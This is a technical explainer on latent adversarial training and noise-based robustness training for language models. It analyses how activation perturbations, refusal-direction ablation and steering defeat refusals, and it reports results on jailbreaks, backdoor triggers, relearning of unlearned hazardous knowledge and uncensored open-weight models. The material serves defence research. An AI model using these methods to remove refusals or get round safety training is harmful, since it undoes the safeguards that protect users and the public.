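# Random, directional and adversarial perturbations in latent-space robustness training

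## Training a model while its internal activations are disturbed

Latent-space robustness training fine-tunes a neural network so that it still behaves well when something disturbs its internal computation. While the network processes a training example, the developer adds a vector to the numbers it has computed partway through, then adjusts the weights so that the output is still right. Early work tried this on image classifiers and small text models. Much of the recent work applies it to large language models, mostly to stop them from producing harmful text.

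In ordinary safety training, a developer shows a chat model harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model learns to refuse similar requests. But *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites a good deal of evidence that fine-tuning usually suppresses an unwanted ability rather than removing it. An unusual prompt or a little further training can bring the ability back.

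### Where the perturbation goes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer then adds its result to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into probabilities for the next token. The vectors a network computes between its input and output are called its latent activations.

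Now cut the model at one layer. Let $f$ be everything before the cut, which turns a prompt $x$ into latent activations $f(x)$, and let $g$ be everything after it, which turns those activations into output. The undisturbed model computes $g(f(x))$. A perturbation $\delta$ enters at the cut, so the disturbed model computes $g(f(x)+\delta)$. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use this split, and a slightly more general version of their objective is

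$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon .$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $y_i$ is the desired output on prompt $x_i$, for instance a refusal. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the desired output becomes less likely. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the maximum size of $\delta_i$, which most papers measure as an L2 norm (the ordinary length of a vector). If every $\delta_i$ is zero, the method is plain fine-tuning.

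In a language model, $f(x)$ has one row per token, and $\delta$ has the same shape. Developers choose which rows and layers to disturb. Casper and colleagues perturbed a single early layer, the fourth of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results by perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit on perturbation size, and they did not perturb the rows for the model's reply.

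Three families of method share this objective and differ only in how they choose $\delta$.

The developer can draw the perturbation at random, usually as isotropic noise, which has the same variance in every direction. Rescaling each draw to length $\epsilon$ fixes its size.

The developer can also pick a direction in advance, a unit vector $\hat r$, and confine the change to it, so that $\delta=\alpha\hat r$ for some strength $\alpha$. The same approach works with a few directions together, and some papers call such a perturbation low-rank. The best-known example of a direction is the refusal direction, the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Directional ablation removes the component of an activation $f(x)$ along $\hat r$, which is the same as adding $\delta=-(\hat r^{\top}f(x))\,\hat r$. The activation itself determines the size of this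 $\delta$, so no separate budget applies.

Finally, the developer can search for a $\delta$ that makes the model fail, usually a separate one for each prompt, by following the gradient of the loss. An untargeted perturbation only raises the loss on the good output:

$$\delta_i=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

A targeted perturbation is chosen to minimise the loss on a specific bad output $\tilde y_i$, such as a harmful answer to the request. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to behave well under targeted or untargeted perturbations. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version that combines the two goals. The adversary maximises the loss on the harmless reply minus the loss on the harmful one, with $\|\delta\|_2<6$, while training adjusts the weights to minimise the same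 quantity.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two perturbations of equal norm can do very unequal damage, so the budget alone does not determine how severe a test is. Casper and colleagues also trained under random perturbations with the same norm as the optimised ones, to separate the effect of optimising the perturbation from the effect of perturbing the activations at all.

### Why disturb activations and not text

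The older method, adversarial training, looks for inputs that make a model fail and trains the model on them. This is straightforward with images, since pixel values vary continuously and the gradient shows how to change each one. It is harder with text, because tokens are discrete and the gradient does not pass through tokenisation. An attacker has to try substitutions, and Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Activations, however, are continuous and $g$ is differentiable, so a single backward pass shows how every coordinate of $\delta$ affects the loss.

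Perturbing a model's activations takes far less computation than searching for adversarial text. Sheshadri and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes needed to harden Llama-2-7B-chat. R2D2, a method that searches for adversarial text and trains on it, took 6,558 times as many passes as plain refusal training. Their own method, which perturbs both the embeddings (the vectors the model first assigns to tokens) and later activations, took 9 times as many as plain refusal training. In GPU hours the gap between the two methods was smaller, about 36-fold, but still large enough that many groups could afford the second method and few could afford R2D2. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) also gives lower computation as a reason for working in latent space, and adds that adversarial prompts are never exhaustive, however many a developer generates.

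The argument that searching over inputs cannot find some failures predates the experiments on large language models. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses an example from Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a large product of two primes, and nobody has publicly factored it. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors. The model can easily check a proposed factorisation, but the developer cannot find the factors, so no search over inputs will expose the behaviour. Christiano suggested relaxing the adversary's task so that it only has to describe a situation in which the model would behave badly, without producing the input.

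In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) turned this into an operation on activations. He imagined an adversary, the Surgeon, that edits the model's internal state during training. The Surgeon only has to find the part of the model that represents "the factors are here" and switch it on, without factoring anything.

Without limits, such an adversary always wins. If the goal is a model that never writes a certain word, the Surgeon can shift the last layer's activations toward that word, which shows nothing about safety. Jermyn proposed keeping the adversary away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and bounding the size of each change. A commenter on the post objected to the bound on each change. If the switch is a single activation that is very large when on, a small change will not flip it, and finding the right set of small changes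 in earlier layers might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the changes instead, so that the adversary could make a few large ones or many small ones. The L2 bound in the objective above works this way.

Latent-space training assumes that failures are easier to trigger by perturbing a model's activations than by changing its input. Casper and colleagues hypothesize that later layers hold more compressed and abstract versions of the concepts a model uses, so a modest perturbation there could trigger a failure that would otherwise take an elaborate prompt. This may not hold for every model. Jermyn acknowledged that a model's computations might be so tangled that no bounded perturbation controls them, and he thought the method would come too late for a model that had already learned robust deception.

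### The threats

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Known jailbreaks use techniques such as persuasive text, role-play, rare languages, coded messages and strings that look like gibberish. Researchers score a defence by the attack success rate against it, which is the share of attempts that produce the unwanted output.

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Someone can plant one by poisoning part of the training data. The trigger can be almost anything, so a developer who does not know it has no obvious examples to train on. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger's group in which a model behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Ordinary adversarial training could make that backdoor stronger.

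Unlearning trains a model to lose specified knowledge, the forget set, while keeping the rest, the retain set. A relearning attack tries to restore the lost knowledge by brief fine-tuning. Che and colleagues fine-tuned models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous biology. Within 16 steps, they could recover more than 30 percentage points of test accuracy under every unlearning method that had left the model useful.

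Relearning is a form of tampering, since it requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. Someone who has the weights can also change the activations directly, or edit the weights so that the model can no longer express its refusal direction. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 original "uncensored" models uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, made by removing refusal directions, by fine-tuning or by related techniques. The number of new models rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a tool released in late 2025 let people remove refusal with one command.

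### Stand-in or actual attack

The same objective can serve two different aims, which are easy to confuse. One is to make a model withstand latent perturbations, and the other is to make it withstand inputs that nobody has thought of yet, such as jailbreaks, triggers and rare accidents. Casper and colleagues explicitly pursue the second, using latent perturbations as a stand-in for those inputs. The threat they consider is "*not* an attacker that has access to the latent space," so they do not much care whether the finished model withstands latent perturbations.

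Other work treats latent attacks as the threat, so the defence is meant to resist latent changes themselves. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who alters a layer's activations while the model is generating its answer, and fine-tunes the model under perturbations at the layers where such changes do most harm. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the weights, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, and unlimited computing time, who estimates the refusal direction and chooses where and how strongly to remove it. The defender can act only once, before the model is released.

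Che and colleagues attack models through weights and activations for two separate purposes, to measure the danger from open weights and to find out whether such attacks predict vulnerability to unfamiliar prompts. Among 65 models made to unlearn biology knowledge, those more vulnerable to latent attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to held-out text attacks, which supports using latent perturbations as a stand-in for unfamiliar text attacks. The correlations were weaker for undisclosed attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, and the researchers name only pruning (deleting some of the weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text as still clearly predictive. In nine models hardened against jailbreaks, they found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between the success of tampering and text attacks, though nine models are too few to show much either way.

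There is also a mathematical reason to distinguish the two aims. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) asked whether any prompt could produce the same activations as steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. Only finitely many prompts exist up to a given length, so the activations they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. If one of these points is shifted by a vector, the probability that it lands exactly on another is zero. Mishra and colleagues prove this for random vectors and for differences of means such as the refusal direction. A vector built to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

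In their tests on 572 harmful requests, a simple text-only attack succeeded against the standard Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a rate of 0.928, and steering succeeded at 0.990. Against a version of the same model trained with LAT, the text attack's success rate fell to 0.000, but steering still succeeded at 0.910. The training worked by Casper and colleagues' standard, at least against this one text attack, but it gave little protection against steering, which anyone can do once the weights are released.

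Latent perturbations may still be useful stand-ins despite the theorem, which concerns only exact matches. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to reproducing a perturbed activation, and a model could fail in the same way from two activations that are close but not identical. Casper and colleagues had already noted that real inputs cannot produce every latent state. They saw this as an advantage of the method, because an adversary with more freedom than a prompt allows may find failures that a search over prompts would miss. However, some of the training may involve states the deployed model will never enter.

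The developer has to decide whether the perturbation $\delta$ should resemble the expected attack, and how closely. If the expected attack is the removal of a refusal direction, the natural choice is to remove one during training and teach the model to refuse regardless. Brugere and colleagues, who propose a rival defence, argue that the resulting robustness is tied to the particular estimate of the direction used in training, and that an attacker can compute another from different prompts, a different layer or a different token. If the expected attack is a prompt nobody has written yet, there is no latent attack to copy, and the developer must choose between noise that favours no direction and a search for the perturbation that harms the model most.

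## Why perturbations of equal size have unequal effects

Two perturbations of the same norm can do different amounts of damage, and how large the difference can be depends on the number of dimensions, d. The examples below use d = 4,096, the number of coordinates per token in the residual stream of Llama-3-8B, so √d = 64.

### How little of a random vector points one way

A model may fail when its activation moves far enough along one unit direction $t$. If a random vector of length ε is equally likely to point in any direction, its squared components along $d$ perpendicular axes add up to ε², and by symmetry each averages ε²/d. Its component along $t$ therefore typically has size about ε/√d, or ε/64 when d = 4096, and is as likely to point away from the failure as toward it. An optimiser that finds $t$ can move the activation the full distance ε toward the failure, 64 times the typical random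 component.

Repeated draws help very little. About 95% of draws have a component along $t$ smaller than ε/32, and fewer than one in a billion have a component of even ε/10. A developer could instead make the noise 64 times as long, so that its typical component along $t$ equals ε. But the activation would then move by 64ε in total, nearly all of it in directions unrelated to the failure, and the model may stop working for other reasons.

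### Searching inside a random subspace

A perturbation can also be partly random and partly optimised. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, drew a random subspace with $m$ dimensions and searched it for the shortest perturbation that changed an image classifier's answer. The direction is purely random when $m=1$, and the search is unrestricted when $m=d$, the dimension of the input space. They proved that the shortest successful perturbation in the subspace is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes.

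Suppose the decision boundary is flat and the gradient $w$ of the classifier's score is the same everywhere. Let $c$ be the amount by which the score has to change. An unrestricted attacker moves straight along $w$ and needs a perturbation of length $c/\|w\|$. An attacker confined to a subspace $S$ can use only $P_S w$, the projection of $w$ onto $S$, and needs a length of $c/\|P_S w\|$. If $S$ is a random $m$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, the projection keeps about $m/d$ of the squared length of $w$. So $\|P_S w\|$ is about $\sqrt{m/d}\,\|w\|$, and the required length grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/m}$.

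With $m=0.01d$ the factor is 10. When $d=4{,}096$, 41 random directions are enough to reduce the disadvantage of randomness from a factor of 64 to 10. Eight directions give a factor of about 23, and 1,024 give a factor of 2. A perturbation can therefore be almost entirely random and still do a lot of damage, as long as an optimiser chooses the small part that is free to vary.

The theorem holds for curved boundaries only if their curvature is low. Fawzi and colleagues fit balls against the boundary from either side and define curvature as the inverse of the smallest resulting radius. The curvature times the distance from the data point to the boundary must be at most about $0.2m/d$. At $m=0.01d$, the radius must be at least about 500 times that distance, so the boundary has to be very flat near the data point. They could not compute the curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they plotted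 two-dimensional slices, which looked nearly flat except where boundaries between different classes met. They also compared the predicted lengths with measured ones for four image classifiers, and the average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 even at $m=0.01d$.

This theorem concerns a fixed classifier. Training changes the boundary, so the theorem does not imply that training on random perturbations gives a 64th of the robustness that training on optimised ones gives. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned an image classifier on adversarial examples for 20 epochs. Its accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 0.2% to 56.9%, and the curvature of its loss fell sharply. Refusal in a language model is also more complicated than the choice between two image classes, because it unfolds over many tokens. The √d and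 √(d/m) factors are best read as describing the model at the start of training.

An attacker or a developer can choose the subspace instead of drawing it at random. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) showed that a subspace's effectiveness depends on how much of the model's gradient lies inside it. Perturbing within a subspace perpendicular to the gradient has no effect, at least while the gradient stays roughly constant. A random $k$-dimensional subspace captures about √(k/d) of the gradient's length. One can do much better by computing the gradient for many inputs and keeping the few directions that account for most of the variation. If the gradients for different inputs point in largely the same direction, a handful of fixed directions will fool the classifier on most inputs. This is the best case for directional perturbations, because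 they then do much of the damage that a separate search for each prompt would do, without the developer running those searches.

### What each kind of training penalises

The next step is to ask how each perturbation changes the training loss. Write $h$ for the undisturbed activation and $\ell(h)$ for the loss as a function of it. Let $g$ be the gradient of this loss and $H$ its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves in each direction. For a small perturbation,

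$$\ell(h+\delta)\approx \ell(h)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta .$$

Take zero-mean noise first, and let Σ be its covariance matrix, so that $t^{\top}\Sigma t$ is the variance of the noise along a unit direction $t$. The linear term averages to zero, since the noise is as likely to point up the gradient as down it. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h+\delta)]\approx \ell(h)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma H).$$

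Isotropic noise of length ε has Σ = (ε²/d)I, where I is the identity matrix. It therefore adds ε²/2 times the average eigenvalue of $H$, which is the average curvature over all directions. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) traces this analysis to Bishop's 1995 work on noise in a network's inputs. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the derivation for a language model's latent activations.

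A Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, so it is not obvious that this term is a penalty at all. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, isolated a part that is never negative under the usual cross-entropy loss. For noise with variance σ² in each coordinate of one layer, it equals

$$\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(J^{\top}H_L J), \qquad H_L=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}.$$

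$J$ holds the derivatives of the network's output scores with respect to the activation, and $p$ is the vector of output probabilities. The noise penalises a network whose scores change quickly when its activations move. Camuto and colleagues checked in small networks that this part was larger than everything it leaves out, both at initialisation and over the first 100 training steps. Networks trained on the formula instead of with noise also followed much the same path as networks trained with noise. The rest of the Hessian may still matter. Bishop dropped it, arguing that it vanishes at the global minimum of the loss, but *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* reports that penalising it through noise on the weights is harmful. Noise on the activations of a large language model could behave differently.

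In the worst case, a perturbation δ of length ε points along the gradient, and the linear term reaches its maximum, ε‖g‖. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) explains that the contributions of the coordinates add up under an optimised perturbation but mostly cancel under random noise. Because the maximum is proportional to the length of the gradient, training on small optimised perturbations is close to penalising that length. The paper's experiments on image classifiers matched this approximation well.

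The effect of a directional perturbation depends on whether its sign is random or fixed. If the developer shifts the activation along $\hat r$ with a random sign, the linear term cancels on average, leaving only the effect of curvature along $\hat r$. If the shift always has the same sign, the linear term remains. Directional ablation is usually the second case, because removing refusal from an activation that contains it moves the activation the same way each time.

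| Perturbation of length ε | Approximate addition to the loss |
|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | (ε²/2d) tr(H) |
| Shift along r̂ with random sign | (ε²/2) r̂ᵀH r̂ |
| Shift along r̂ with fixed sign | ε gᵀr̂ + (ε²/2) r̂ᵀH r̂ |
| Untargeted optimised perturbation | ε‖g‖ |

A targeted perturbation steps against $\tilde g$, the gradient of the loss on a specific bad output. To first order, this raises the loss on the good output by $-\varepsilon\,g^{\top}\tilde g/\|\tilde g\|$, which is less than the maximum of $\varepsilon\|g\|$ unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

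Halving ε halves the penalty from an optimised perturbation but cuts the penalty from noise to a quarter. A small budget therefore weakens noise training more than it weakens training with optimised perturbations.

Isotropic noise is even weaker relative to noise along the most curved directions when only a few directions are strongly curved. Suppose ten eigenvalues of $H$ are equal and the other 4,086 are zero. Noise restricted to those ten directions then adds about 410 times as much to the loss as isotropic noise of the same length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers, where only a few eigenvalues were large and the gradient tended to line up with the most curved direction. The average cosine between the two was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random vectors. They used this to design a defence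 that needs less computation and flattens the loss along directions likely to be highly curved, rather than sampling directions evenly. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, it kept 36.3% accuracy under attack, against 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for ordinary training.

This analysis assumes small δ, and it may describe a well-trained chat model poorly. If the model already gives a refusal a probability near 1, then $g$ and $H_L$ are both close to zero, and every small perturbation looks harmless, even though a larger one may still flip the answer. Researchers have had to measure how language models respond to larger perturbations.

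### Measured sensitivity in language models

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) perturbed the residual stream of six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated an activation at an early layer toward a chosen direction, kept its length constant, and recorded how far the activation near the end of the network moved. Small rotations had almost no effect, which they call an activation plateau, but beyond some angle the effect grew quickly. The most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive, measured by the change in next-token probabilities.

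Some of the sensitive directions were differences of mean activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". A developer finds the refusal direction in much the same way. These directions had a further property that the quadratic formula above cannot capture. The researchers modelled the response to a perturbation $v$ as a function of

$$\sum_i w_i\,|f_i^{\top}v|^{q},$$

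where the $f_i$ are candidate feature directions and the weights $w_i$ set how sensitive the model is to each. (They call the exponent $p$.) With $q=2$ this is an ordinary quadratic form. With a larger $q$, a perturbation split between two features has less effect than the same amount concentrated on one. They fitted $q$ to pairs of directions and got a median of about 2.3 for the contrastive directions and very close to 2 for random ones.

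The effect is small for a single pair of features. At $q=2.3$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive features has to be about 5% longer to leave the plateau. But the effect grows as the perturbation spreads over more features. If the same formula held for a perturbation spread evenly over 4,096 equally sensitive directions, the perturbation would have to be about 1.7 times as long. At $q=3$, the low end of what Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured in a toy network with known features, it would have to be 4 times as long. They tested only pairs and did not make this extrapolation to 4,096 directions, but the effect clearly makes isotropic noise weaker than the quadratic analysis implies.

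Older evidence comes from GPT-2, a much smaller model. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that, from the third layer onward, the slope of the loss was significantly larger along differences between pairs of real activations than along random directions. Because this is a first-order result, it is relevant to the gradient penalty as well as to plateaus.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested longer perturbations against carefully chosen baselines. Earlier comparisons had moved an activation toward another, which also subtracts part of the original, and this subtraction alone has a large effect. Lee and Heimersheim avoided it by using the difference between two unrelated activations. They also used differences between artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. At equal length, both kinds of difference changed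 the output more than isotropic noise did, and the gap between their effects almost disappeared.

This affects how to interpret any experiment that compares optimised perturbations with isotropic noise of the same norm. If training on the optimised perturbations works better, the search may be the reason, but some of the advantage may come simply from moving activations in directions along which they normally vary. Noise whose covariance matches that of the activations would be a fairer control, and it needs no gradient search.

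### The cost of choosing the wrong directions

A developer who expects a particular kind of attack can concentrate the noise on a few directions. The following calculation shows how good the developer's guess has to be. It does not come from a published paper and needs only the covariance formula above.

Let the developer choose $k$ perpendicular directions and spread a total variance of ε² evenly over them. Let $t$ be the direction of the actual threat, and let $p$ now stand for its squared projection onto the chosen subspace. So $p$ is 1 if $t$ lies inside the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. The variance along the threat is

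$$t^{\top}\Sigma t=\frac{\varepsilon^2 p}{k},$$

while isotropic noise with the same total variance gives ε²/d. The chosen subspace is better when

$$p>\frac{k}{d}.$$

For $k=8$ and $d=4{,}096$, the threshold is $p=0.00195$. The cosine between the threat and the subspace is $\sqrt{p}$, so it only has to exceed about 0.044.

| Cosine between threat and 8-dimensional subspace | Variance along threat, relative to isotropic noise |
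|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.044 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 128 |
| 1 | 512 |

Exceeding $k/d$ is a very low bar, because a threat direction picked at random has an average $p$ of exactly $k/d$. Perturbations chosen using any real information about the threat should therefore do better than isotropic noise on average. Researchers have measured whether attacks on refusal overlap with the refusal direction by more than $k/d$.

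In the first row, the threat is perpendicular to all eight directions, so the noise never moves the activation along it and, to this order of approximation, training does not flatten the loss in that direction. An attacker who knows the chosen directions has a strong reason to look for such a threat.

Isotropic noise is the best protection against this outcome. For any covariance matrix with total variance ε², the variances along $d$ perpendicular axes add up to ε², so at least one axis gets no more than ε²/d. Only isotropic noise gives every direction exactly ε²/d, so it maximises the variance along the least-covered direction. Even so, in 4,096 dimensions the typical displacement along any one direction is only ε/64.

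A developer can also split the budget, giving half the variance to the eight chosen directions and half to isotropic noise. A threat inside the subspace then still gets about 256 times the variance it would get from purely isotropic noise, and a threat perpendicular to the subspace gets half. That looks like a good trade unless the developer has no idea which threats to expect. However, more variance along a threat does not translate directly into more robustness. The calculation measures how strongly training initially works to flatten the loss along a direction, and once the loss is flat there, more variance helps little.

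Optimised perturbations don't require guessing a direction, since the search chooses one for each prompt and updates it as the weights change. Their coverage is also uneven, because the search applies all of ε in the direction it finds. A second failure in a perpendicular direction gets no perturbation until it becomes the easier one to find. A developer can narrow the search only as far as its intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions it needs to succeed.

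### Two meanings of equal size

So far, equal size has meant equal norm. Many papers instead describe noise by its variance in each coordinate, and the two conventions give very different comparisons. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate has a norm of about σ√d, which is 6.4 when σ = 0.1 and d = 4,096.

Suppose an optimised perturbation has norm ε. Noise of the same norm has a standard deviation of ε/64 per coordinate and a component of about ε/64 along the threat direction, so it looks weak by comparison. If the developer instead sets the standard deviation per coordinate to ε, the noise has a component of about ε along the threat direction, matching the optimised perturbation. The noise then looks competitive, but its total norm is 64ε, so it disturbs the model far more overall. Either comparison can be useful, but a result under one does not carry over to the other.

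Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider a linear classifier for small images with 3,072 coordinates. If it errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image when σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original, but the nearest error is only about 0.23 away. The typical distance grows with √d, where d is the number of coordinates, while the distance to the nearest error is σ times a constant set by the error rate and does not depend on d. Real image classifiers came close to this linear prediction, so even a small error rate under large noise suggested that much smaller optimised perturbations would succeed.

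Casper and colleagues matched perturbations by norm, but Dang and colleagues specify their noise by its variance ν in each coordinate. For each token, this noise has a length of about √(νd), where d is the width of the model, so the same ν gives longer noise in a wider model. Comparing the two sets of perturbations therefore requires converting ν to a length first.

In a language model, δ has one row for each token, so the effect of ε depends on whether it limits each row or the whole matrix. If it limits each row, the perturbation of a 100-token prompt can have a total norm of up to 10ε. If it limits the whole matrix, an optimiser can put the entire perturbation on one token, while isotropic noise spreads over 409,600 coordinates (100 tokens × 4,096 dimensions) and has a component of only about ε/640 along any one direction.

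The choice of measure also affects which training method appears to work better. Ford and colleagues compared classifiers trained on Gaussian noise with an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, both methods increased the amount of noise a classifier could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error that a search could find, but noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance and adversarial training on distance. Neither method helped with every kind of change. On the most severe reduction in contrast, the adversarially trained classifier was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for one trained normally.

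## Random noise in the activations

Training with random noise takes almost no extra computation, while an optimised perturbation needs at least one extra forward and backward pass per search step. Training with noise also doesn't require an example of the failure the developer wants to prevent.

The developer still has to choose where to add the noise. It usually goes into the activations of the model being trained, but it can also go into the training target. In that case, a frozen copy of the model processes the same text, the developer adds noise to the copy's activations, and the model being trained learns to match those noisy activations. The two versions use nearly the same code but change the training loss in different ways.

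### Choosing the scale

Noise with the same variance ν per coordinate can be mild at one layer and overwhelming at another, because its effect depends on how long it is relative to the activations at that layer. Suppose a typical activation has length 20 and dimension d = 4,096. Then ν = 0.001 gives noise of length √(νd) ≈ 2, a tenth of the activation's length, while ν = 0.1 gives noise about as long as the activation.

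Too little noise may never move the activation off the plateaus that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured, which leaves the model with almost no training signal, but too much noise stops the model from producing language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used Gaussian noise, a standard method, to erase information inside a model. In 6 of 10 test cases, the noise sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated characters, code fragments and HTML tags. The paper's main findings held when neutral words replaced the noise, but the sizes of the measured effects were open to doubt because the noisy baseline was partly degenerate. Noise training has a similar problem, because a model that learns to cope with degenerate states may have learned little about the milder disturbances it will meet in use.

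*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that models can recognise when the activations at one sentence have been perturbed, either by masking some of them or by adding Gaussian noise. A model that can detect noise in its activations could, in principle, learn to behave well only when the noise is present. Nobody has shown that noise training has this result, but the possibility is a reason to test noise-trained models on disturbances other than noise.

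### Random Noise Augmentation

The most developed use of noise for this purpose is Random Noise Augmentation. Dang and colleagues designed it to fix a side effect of unlearning they had found, in which unlearned models also fail on ordinary questions that contain a word from the forget set.

They explain this as an accidental backdoor. Representation-based unlearning methods push the activations on forget-set text toward a chosen target, typically a random vector. Preference-based methods train the model to disprefer the answers in the forget set. Either way, the model can learn to link particular words with disrupted behaviour. Those words then act as triggers wherever they occur, even in questions unrelated to the forbidden subject.

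Unlearning methods usually have a second part that protects ordinary abilities. It keeps the model close to a frozen reference model, the original before unlearning, on the retain set. Random Noise Augmentation changes only this part. In each training step, the developer

1. draws some forget-set text and some retain-set text;
2. runs the reference model on the retain-set text and records its activations $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ at a chosen layer;
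3. draws noise $\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\nu I)$ and adds it to those activations;
4. computes the retain loss with the noisy activations as the target, leaves the forget loss as it was, and updates the weights on a weighted sum of the two.

For a representation-based method with a squared-error retain loss, the objective is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x,\delta}\,\big\|h_\theta(x)-\big(h_{\text{ref}}(x)+\delta\big)\big\|^2 ,$$

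where $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation of the model in training and α sets the weight of the retain loss. The method needs the reference model's activations in any case, so the only added work is drawing the noise and adding it.

Dang and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions on many subjects. They replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term from the forget set. This would make most questions easier for a person, because an out-of-place virus name is simple to rule out. Someone guessing among the remaining three options would be right 33% of the time instead of 25%.

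The unlearned models' accuracy fell by an average of 23.3 for representation-based methods and 43.3 for preference-based ones. Random Noise Augmentation recovered 66.3% and 51.7% of the loss, respectively. Applied to the average falls, those rates leave drops of about 8 and 21. This is a considerable improvement for a method that takes so little compute and whose noise contains no information about which word the test will use. But the repaired models are still far from normal, especially the preference-based ones, and the test is narrow because it uses a single virus name.

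As Dang and colleagues raised ν, the gain in robustness levelled off. This is unsurprising, since the model also learns what to preserve from the noisy target. In the squared-error objective above, the random part of the retain gradient grows with √ν while the useful part stays the same. Averaging over the 500 training steps they used shrinks the random part by a factor of about 22, but with enough noise it would still outweigh the useful part.

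### What the guarantee promises

Dang and colleagues also give a theorem about how often the method works. They model the effect of a forget word as isotropic noise in the activations, with variance η, and approximate the loss as linear. They then compare how the word changes the loss in the noise-trained model and in the ordinary unlearned model. The noise-trained model counts as rejecting the disturbance when its loss does not move in the same direction as the ordinary model's.

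If η = ν and the two models have loss gradients of equal length, the probability of rejection is about 0.35. It rises as ν grows but cannot exceed 0.5.

The limit can be understood in terms of correlation. Two zero-mean Gaussian quantities with correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. This probability is 0 when they are perfectly correlated and 0.5 when they are unrelated, and a probability of 0.35 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. So under the theorem, the noise-trained model's response to the forget word can at best be unrelated to the ordinary model's response.

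This is much weaker than the term "reject" suggests. Opposite signs cover two situations, which are equally likely under the theorem's assumptions. In about 18% of cases the word raises the loss of only the ordinary unlearned model, and in another 18% it raises the loss of only the noise-trained one. The probability of opposite signs also does not measure how much either loss rises. A shorter gradient could make a model far more robust, because the word would barely affect its loss, but the probability would not directly capture that improvement.

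The levelling off in the experiments resembles the theorem's approach to 0.5, but it is poor evidence for the theorem because almost any account of the method would predict diminishing returns from adding noise to a training target.

### Whether a forget word acts like noise

The theorem depends on treating a forget word as isotropic noise. Dang and colleagues support this assumption with a plot of activations projected onto the top two principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The plot cannot establish that the noise is isotropic, because a disturbance that varied equally along two directions and not at all along the other 4,094 would also appear as a round cloud.

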